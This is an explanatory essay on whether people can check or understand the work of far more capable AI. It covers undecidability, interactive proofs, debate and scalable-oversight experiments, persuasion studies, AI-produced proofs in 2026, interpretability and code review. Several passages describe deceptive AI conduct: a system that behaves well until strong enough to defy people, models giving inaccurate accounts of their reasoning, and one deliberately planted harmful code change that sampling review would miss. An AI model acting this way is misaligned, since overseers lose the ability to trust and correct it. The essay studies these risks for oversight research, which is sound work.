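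Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a gatekeeper who lets programs run only if they will never open a certain safe. One program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but Pérez-Acle treated it as unproved in November 2026. He ran the program for a million steps. It checked every even number in its search up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut, but it might still open at the next number. To judge this program, the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture.

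No gatekeeper can judge every program correctly. Suppose someone claims to have built one that can. An opponent can then write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. The program opens the vault if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so the gatekeeper is wrong either way.

This argument would also apply to a superintelligent gatekeeper, as long as that gatekeeper was a program. Rice's theorem is therefore poor evidence that humans in particular would be unable to understand a superintelligence.

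The theorem also concerns every possible program, whereas engineers only have to judge the ones they want to use. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes designing AI so that people can prove things about it. Engineers would start with a few operations they had proved safe, and combine them only in ways that kept the proof valid. The paper also proposes that every system have a guaranteed stopping point, such as a counter that ends its work after a fixed number of steps. Without one, an AI agent might run for ever and never produce a final output that anyone could judge.

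Engineers already use gatekeepers that avoid the problem. Pérez-Acle's examples include the Linux operating system's checker for certain add-on programs, which accepts only those it can prove safe and so rejects some harmless ones. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires whoever supplies a program to include a proof that it is safe, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid either method, because both can reject safe programs.

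A time limit makes perfect judgement possible, but not necessarily practical. If programs can run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sealed test. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. Testing every possible input can also take far too long. A neural network that reads only 300 bits at a time has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

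Most programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random and found that about 1.6% would open the safe. A test of 128 steps caught all of these. The serious difficulty comes from programs designed to fool the gatekeeper, which a hostile superintelligence might write. A gatekeeper that rejected everything it couldn't prove safe would still keep them out, but it might reject many useful programs too.

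These methods are harder to apply to AI that acts in society. Developers train today's large neural networks to perform well rather than building them from parts with proven behaviour. The rule is also harder to write, because "harming people" is not a definite event in the way that opening a safe is. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that would block any output that broke a rule, but accept that the main practical difficulty would be defining the rule.

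### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes rely on a result that they don't understand. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The multiplication doesn't show how Cole found the two numbers, which reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Mathematicians can now check AI-written proofs in a similar way, by having a simple program test each step.

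Some claims have no proof short enough to read, but a weak checker may still be able to test a much stronger "prover" by asking it unpredictable questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she swapped them. Her friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

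In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several other computer scientists, proved that interactive proofs let a checker with limited time test any answer that a computer could work out with limited memory, however long the computer took. For example, the checker could test a prover's claim that one player can force a win in a long game, even if listing every line of play would take longer than the age of the universe.

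The method turns such a claim into a claim about the total of a very long sum. Suppose that the sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms:

1. The prover states the total. It also supplies a short formula, which should give one half of the sum when the checker puts in 0 and the other half when she puts in 1.
2. The checker confirms that the two halves add up to the total. She then picks a random number and puts it into the formula.
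3. The prover has to defend the result as the total of a new sum with half as many terms.
4. They repeat this until, after 300 rounds, only one term remains. The checker works it out herself and compares it with the prover's last answer.

If the original total was false, the prover has to supply a false formula to make the halves add up. The false formula and the true one give the same result for only a few numbers. The checker's random number is almost certainly not one of them, so the prover has to defend another false total. This continues until the last round, when the checker discovers the error.

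The guarantee would hold even against a superintelligent prover, as long as it can't predict or influence the random numbers. But an honest prover has to do an enormous amount of work, and no real machine could add up 2³⁰⁰ terms one by one. In practice, the method suits claims about calculations that a machine can finish but a person can't repeat.

### Social questions that no one can check this way

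An interactive proof works only if the claim is exact and the checker can carry out the last step herself. Many questions a government might ask a superintelligence meet neither condition.

| What the superintelligence claims | How people could check it without following its reasoning |
|---|---|
| This timetable never puts two trains on the same track | Go through the timetable |
| This program never sends patients' records outside the hospital | Check a proof supplied with the program |
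| This drug halves deaths from sepsis | Run a clinical trial |
| This tax reform will reduce poverty over 30 years | Try it in a few regions and wait |
| This constitution is fair | No agreed test |

A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, but it takes time and puts patients at risk. A regional trial of a tax reform is less reliable, because businesses and workers can move in or out of the region, and waiting 30 years for results may be too long. Trials don't help with decisions that can't be reversed. If a superintelligence recommended putting AI in charge of a country's nuclear weapons, the government could run simulations, but after a real failure it might be too late for anyone to learn from it.

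Questions of fairness are different because people disagree about what would make an answer right, which leaves no last step for a checker to carry out. A superintelligence could offer arguments for its constitution, but citizens would have to judge those arguments themselves, which they could do only if they understood them.

Even a successful check covers only the claim that someone thought to test. A timetable that passes a check for clashes may still leave a village without trains on Sundays, and a drug shown to prevent deaths from sepsis may still damage the kidneys. People therefore need to understand enough about what could go wrong to know what to test.

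Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules about a program's visible actions, because a checker can confirm these afterward. For example, a government could require an AI system to get an official's signature before moving public money. A checker could easily confirm that the official had signed, but not that she had understood what she was approving.

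## Experiments: can people and weaker models judge the work of stronger ones?

An official may approve a plan without understanding it, but an experimenter could check her understanding by testing her on similar cases. Nobody can run that test with a superintelligence yet, so researchers study people in fields where machines already far surpass them, such as chess, or have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one.

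### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. If people were like Vinge's goldfish, even the best players couldn't learn what AlphaZero had discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether they could:

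1. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a pattern of activity in its network that was stronger in the chosen line, and treated each such pattern as a possible chess concept.
2. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it, and kept only concepts that helped this student with new positions.
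3. They discarded concepts that patterns from human games could describe just as well.
4. They taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 would pass both. The 976 that failed the first test weren't necessarily beyond human understanding. The student in that test was a program, and many of the discarded patterns may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position.

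Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

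In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position so much that White could later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure with a concept that involved valuing space on the board above captured pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed it in a new position afterwards.

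The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman chess ideas, though the improvement was only 11 more correct answers. The experiment had no comparison group of untaught players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, which a player could do without understanding all the reasons for it. Schut and colleagues also had trouble putting the concepts into words. And because they selected ideas that were easy to teach to a program, their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

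### Weak supervisors and strong students

The grandmasters only had to learn from a stronger player, but an overseer also has to correct a stronger AI system. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as providing reliable supervision for AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of the problem in which a small AI model replaced the human overseer. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to answer a set of questions. They then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers.

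Suppose the small model scores 60%, while GPT-4 scores 90% after training on correct answers and 75% after training on the small model's answers. GPT-4 has then recovered half of the 30-point gap. On language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap. GPT-4 could outperform the small model because it already had most of the ability it needed, and the answers mainly showed it which task to perform.

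The results were much worse when GPT-4 had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This result is more worrying for oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. The small model's mistakes may also differ from those of a human overseer. If people consistently mistook confident answers for correct ones, a strong model could learn to sound confident.

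### Debate

An overseer may judge an AI system's work better if a second system points out mistakes in it. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, but 89% when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

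Later experiments used language models. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

That advantage may disappear when the debaters have no text to quote. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges and found that debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were just more capable than the judge. Those mixed results are more relevant to superintelligence, because its main advantage over people might be its reasoning.

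A dishonest debater could also hide a mistake in an argument too long for anyone to search. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be sound. Any one step will look convincing, but the chance that all of them are sound is only about 37%. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that theorists have begun to study when debate would still work against such arguments.

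### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chance of success depends on the capability gap between it and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different abilities play against one another in four games: debate; Mafia, a party game about identifying secret killers; a search for a flaw hidden in computer code; and a war game.

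They rated the models using Elo scores, which chess players also use. A player who is *d* points behind an opponent has an expected success rate of

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player's chance of winning is 50% against an equal opponent, 24% when 200 points behind, and 9% when 400 points behind. Each model had one score for general ability and others for its skill at overseeing or evading oversight in a particular game.

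The fitted curve shows how skill in a game depends on general ability. It is flat at first, because the weakest models can't play the game. It then rises in a straight line and flattens again once models have mastered it. In noughts and crosses the upper plateau is low, because a superintelligence could play no better than a careful child.

Suppose skill on both sides rises one point for each point of general ability, and the rules favour neither side. An overseer with a general score of 1,000 would be 400 points behind a system scoring 1,400, so it would succeed 9% of the time. If skill rose half as fast, the overseer would be 200 points behind and succeed 24% of the time. On the curve's upper plateau, the gap in general ability would make no difference.

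Engels and colleagues also examined a plan in which people use a trusted AI system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that system to oversee the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but there are more checks that could fail. For example, suppose the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points:

| Steps used to cross a 400-point gap | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
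|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better here than either one or four. In the actual games, the estimated chance of crossing a 400-point gap was about 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for the other three games, and it was lower for larger gaps.

Debate therefore looks the most promising of the four, but it would still fail almost half the time. These percentages depend on the rules, so an overseer with more time or better tools might succeed more often. The games are also poor evidence about gaps much larger than those the researchers tested, because the straight part of the curve might not continue.

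### Judging research proposals

Many games and quizzes have clear answers, but an overseer may have to judge which of two plans is wiser. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such judgements about AI safety research. Companies may want AI to do this research if AI's abilities improve faster than people can study the dangers.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

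Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Human experts agreed with the researcher in an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues calculated this by checking how often scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, favoured the same proposal. The estimate is rough because different people sometimes scored the two proposals in a pair. When the same person scored both, agreement was 83%, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

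Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but doing well at other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

Some of the models' mistakes seem fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence in one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though in a test of only 18 pairs.

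The human result also looks better than it would in everyday work. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when a researcher was strongly confident, and it rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only large differences in score. The models could not discuss their answers with one another. The test therefore shows that models are worse at predicting experts' confident, considered views, but not that they are worse than an expert working alone.

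AI does better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026) tested judgement about experiments with measurable results, and the best model beat the human experts. Similarly, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A government might therefore be able to trust AI to design a trial of a new curriculum before it could trust it to decide what schools should teach.

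### Can a judge be talked round?

A judge who can spot bad arguments when calm may still be swayed by a very persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. A comparison group had an ordinary chat about something else.

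The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, while AI moved them by about 13. Debaters who came back for coaching, which let them practise against the AI, moved views by 9.7 points.

AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. A debater's average reply had 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

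This is more worrying because people had trouble telling which claims were true. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth. They had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief, and people rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could undo the effect.

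AI could also change what people did. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. But a short-lived change of mind is enough if an overseer has to approve a plan the same day.

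Persuasion may also be much weaker when people aren't taking part in a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation with an ordinary chatbot moved opinion by 21 points.

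Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a long argument about politics. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) also finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world. This is reassuring about voters, who can close the chat window, but much less so about people who oversee AI systems. A civil servant whose job is to question an AI system about its plans has to read its arguments, perhaps every day, so her situation is closer to that of the participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

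She might protect herself by limiting the length of the system's replies, though a limit could also exclude facts she needs. She could also have a second AI system argue the other side. In the debates about stories, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, so persuasive skill may help a judge if both sides have it. The second system would not protect her if the two systems cooperated to mislead her or shared a mistaken belief.

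### From games and quizzes to policy

Researchers can score most of these experiments only because someone already knows the answer, such as which response fits the story, which line of code contains the flaw or which move AlphaZero would play. A minister deciding whether an AI system is right to recommend raising the pension age would have no answer key, and the results might take decades to appear.

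TASTE comes closer to this problem by using expert opinion as the standard, but a judge then loses points whenever it is right and the experts are wrong. If the experts are right about 80% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score only 80%. Such a test can show that a model has worse judgement than the experts, but not that it has better judgement.

Policy also involves disagreements about aims. In chess the aim is to win, so a player can accept a surprising move by AlphaZero once she sees that it works. But a pensioner and a young worker may understand a pension reform equally well and still disagree about whether it is fair.

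Apart from the roles they were playing, the models in these experiments also had little reason to deceive anyone. If a system with its own goals behaved well only until it was strong enough to defy people, its high scores in debates about short stories would be little evidence that its advice on war was safe to follow.

Past policy decisions could provide a more realistic test. Researchers could give judges the information that a government had in 1990, let AI systems argue for different policies, and compare the judges' choices with what happened. But researchers would know the results of only the policy that the government chose. The AI systems might also remember the outcome from their training instead of predicting it.

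## How far people understand the AI systems now in use

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a good place to look for the first signs of AI work that people can't understand, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no one follows it. That check rules out a mistake in the proof as the reason experts can't follow it. They may lack the time to study it or the tools to make it readable, or it may be beyond them.

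### What a computer check covers

Most of these proofs came in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. The small program that tests each step is called the kernel. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any such proof written by AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

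1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code run through Lean without errors?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer the last three questions. People have to answer the first by reading the statement, but the statement may be only a few lines long even when its proof is millions of lines long.

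A Lean check doesn't cover any written explanation that comes with the code. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported that the result had passed a check in Lean. But Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who understood the written proof would therefore have understood a different proof from the one the computer had checked.

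In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to produce a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that its general strategy was clear, although their paper still needed proper writing up. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution, then shows that an exact one exists nearby. Tao noted that this was one of the approaches experts had expected, so the AI's contribution here was to complete it.

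### Matrix multiplication and spanning trees

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. For grids with n rows and n columns, the obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true limit to be 2. OpenAI's models proved that the limit is exactly 9/4. For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion steps instead of the trillion required by the obvious method.

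OpenAI published the faster method for multiplying matrices on 2 October, and outside researchers soon rebuilt it in their own ways. Rafael Pass found an independent proof. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result from the complex numbers to every number system that mathematicians call a field. They also proved that no argument of the same type could give an exponent below 9/4, which takes much more than following the original line by line. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written up the method for other computer scientists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

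On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. A better method could be used to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until it was smaller than a separate result allows. Lean confirms the exponent only for calculations that don't use division, while the written theorem also allows division. Six days after the release, Maier thought the proof's structure was clear but knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed it. That is too soon to tell whether specialists can follow a proof of this length.

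In a November paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song give a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects a whole network, such as the least cable needed to join every village in a district. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas before publishing them.

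### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest candidate for an AI result that people can't understand is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge, of Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He released only a four-page note and the Lean code, because he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

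People then made progress quickly, as Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, record:

- **20 November:** Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of code in 175,187 files.
- **21 November:** The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, which several independently written checkers had accepted.
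- **22 November:** Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 265-page draft guide. It reduced the central estimate to 13 hypotheses but didn't prove them.
- **25 November:** Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition of about 300,000.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that left out one necessary bound.

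The outline is not hard to state. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the proof, divides it into three parts:

1. Number theory puts a ceiling on a certain sum over the primes, across long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

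Mathematicians understand the methods in the last two parts well. The ceiling is the difficult part. It depends on a chain of about √x steps called theta lifts, where x is the length of the sum. Alpöge credits Claude with that idea. By early December, experts could follow the plan of the proof but had not yet written out its hardest part for human readers.

The length of the code makes the proof look more daunting than it is. Someone who read 300 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 29 years to read the original, but only six months to read the readable edition. Length also doesn't measure how deep the ideas are. In September Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is more than 13 million lines long, although experts have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

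### Mathematicians who are not satisfied

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the proof "basically incomprehensible". He also reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The real figure was 60,000, and Alpöge guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. An argument full of needless detail is opaque in the sense used here, because editing can make it clearer. Sernau had already done some of that editing in a rewrite.

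In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a more serious complaint from Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Lean confirms each step, but mathematicians also want to know which few ideas make the steps work, so that they can use those ideas on other problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained such ideas.

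In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the AI results do not count as a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it has to give them insight. They are right that a list of true statements would be a poor substitute for mathematics. But their definition oddly implies that if someone explains the code next year, it will become a proof even though no line has changed. Their objection is also about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't show that people are unable to understand the argument.

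Mathematicians have often needed far longer than two weeks to understand proofs written by people. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and teams of mathematicians had to write long accounts to fill in the details. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but one part remained open until 2004, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof. If people only partly understand a proof after two weeks, that is therefore weak evidence that they can't understand it fully.

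The quick progress on Riemann is also weaker evidence of human understanding than it looks, because Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems and Sernau's group used Claude to shorten the code. It shows what experts can follow with AI's help. Relying on AI in this way is fairly safe in mathematics, where Lean can check a rewritten proof, but most policy advice has no such test.

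The proof also seems to be built from ideas people already had. On a first look, Tao thought it drew on the full power of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of modern mathematics, so experts in those areas have somewhere to start. If a superintelligence worked with concepts of its own, they might find nothing familiar to start from, and no result from 2026 tests that possibility.

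### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem shows that a proof can remain unsatisfying for decades even when people understand its plan. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that each arrangement could be replaced by something smaller, giving a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

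A student can learn this plan in an afternoon, but no one could work through all the cases by hand. Other mathematicians published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a system similar to Lean could check. This work settled doubts about the program but did not give a short reason why four colours are enough. There may be no shorter explanation than the long list of cases.

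Something similar could happen to parts of AI's mathematics. Better tools can remove needless detail, but they can't shorten an argument that has no shorter form. The four-colour proof is hard because it has too many cases, though its idea is simple, while the Riemann proof is hard because it joins many difficult ideas. People have a better record with the second kind of difficulty, since students now learn in a year what specialists once took a generation to discover.

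### Looking inside a model

People could check Claude's proof without knowing how Claude found it. An overseer who wants to know why a model recommended one policy over another has a harder job, and may need to look inside the model. Research that tries to do this is called interpretability. A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. A developer can read every one of these numbers, but it is hard to find out what they mean.

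Researchers usually look for the inputs that make a neuron or group of neurons respond, then test their guess about what it does by changing its activity. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its models that appeared when text or pictures concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern artificially, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers, so the pattern did affect what the model wrote.

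Researchers have sometimes worked out the whole method that a very small network uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained one to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. The trained network looked like a mass of meaningless numbers, but the researchers found that it treats each input as an angle and combines the angles with standard trigonometry. This is an unusual way to add, but anyone who remembers sines and cosines can follow it.

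Large models are much harder to understand. The usual view is that they have to store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if researchers look at positive and negative outputs separately. Otherwise, a neuron whose output rises for one thing and falls for another seems to mix the two. In separate work, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

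Both findings suggest that some of the muddle is opacity. But knowing what individual neurons do doesn't fully explain a decision. If a decision depends on 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90% chance of having a clear function, all 20 will be clear only about 12% of the time. Real decisions involve many more neurons, although most may matter very little. Even a complete list of functions wouldn't show how the neurons work together.

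An easier source of information is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it isn't always accurate. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One group of neurons estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could tell what had really happened only because they had looked inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As models show less of their reasoning, overseers will depend more on interpretability, which can so far explain only fragments of what a large model does.

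### More than anyone has time to read

People often fail to understand an AI system's work only because nobody has looked at it. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. In mid-November Buzzard noted that many of them had not yet been through the strictest Lean tests. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean proof. Any mathematician would understand the error once someone pointed it out.

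People can also overlook a good result. To prove its lower bound for matrix multiplication, OpenAI's model first proved a result about how much work it takes to tell whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a problem open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed. Two outside mathematicians recognised it when they read the proof. They needed only the time to read the paper and the knowledge to see what it contained, not better tools or greater intelligence than OpenAI's staff.

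McBurnett quotes Tao as proposing that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which means checking, explaining and improving a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". This would lead more people to work on the backlog, but it would not help much if AI's output grew far faster than the number of people who could read it.

Leading AI companies have the same difficulty with code, even though code is normally much easier to follow than a neural network because people designed programming languages to be readable. In a typical review, an engineer or an AI agent proposes a change, software tests it automatically, and another engineer reads the altered lines before approving them. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't distinguish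 engineers who studied every line from those who told an AI agent what to build and approved the result because it passed its tests.

Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. If the company's engineers still wrote as much as before, there would be about five times as much code to review, and reviewers with the same hours would have to read five times as fast or leave four-fifths of it unread. In practice, engineers who write less have more time to review, and another AI system can do a first review. But that system may miss the same mistakes as Claude, especially if Anthropic also developed it.

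Reviewers can also read a random sample of changes, which can keep ordinary errors down. If 1% of changes are faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. Sampling is much less likely to find rare faults, so it offers almost no protection against an AI system that inserts one harmful change on purpose. If a single change out of 100,000 contains a hidden flaw, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the flaw.

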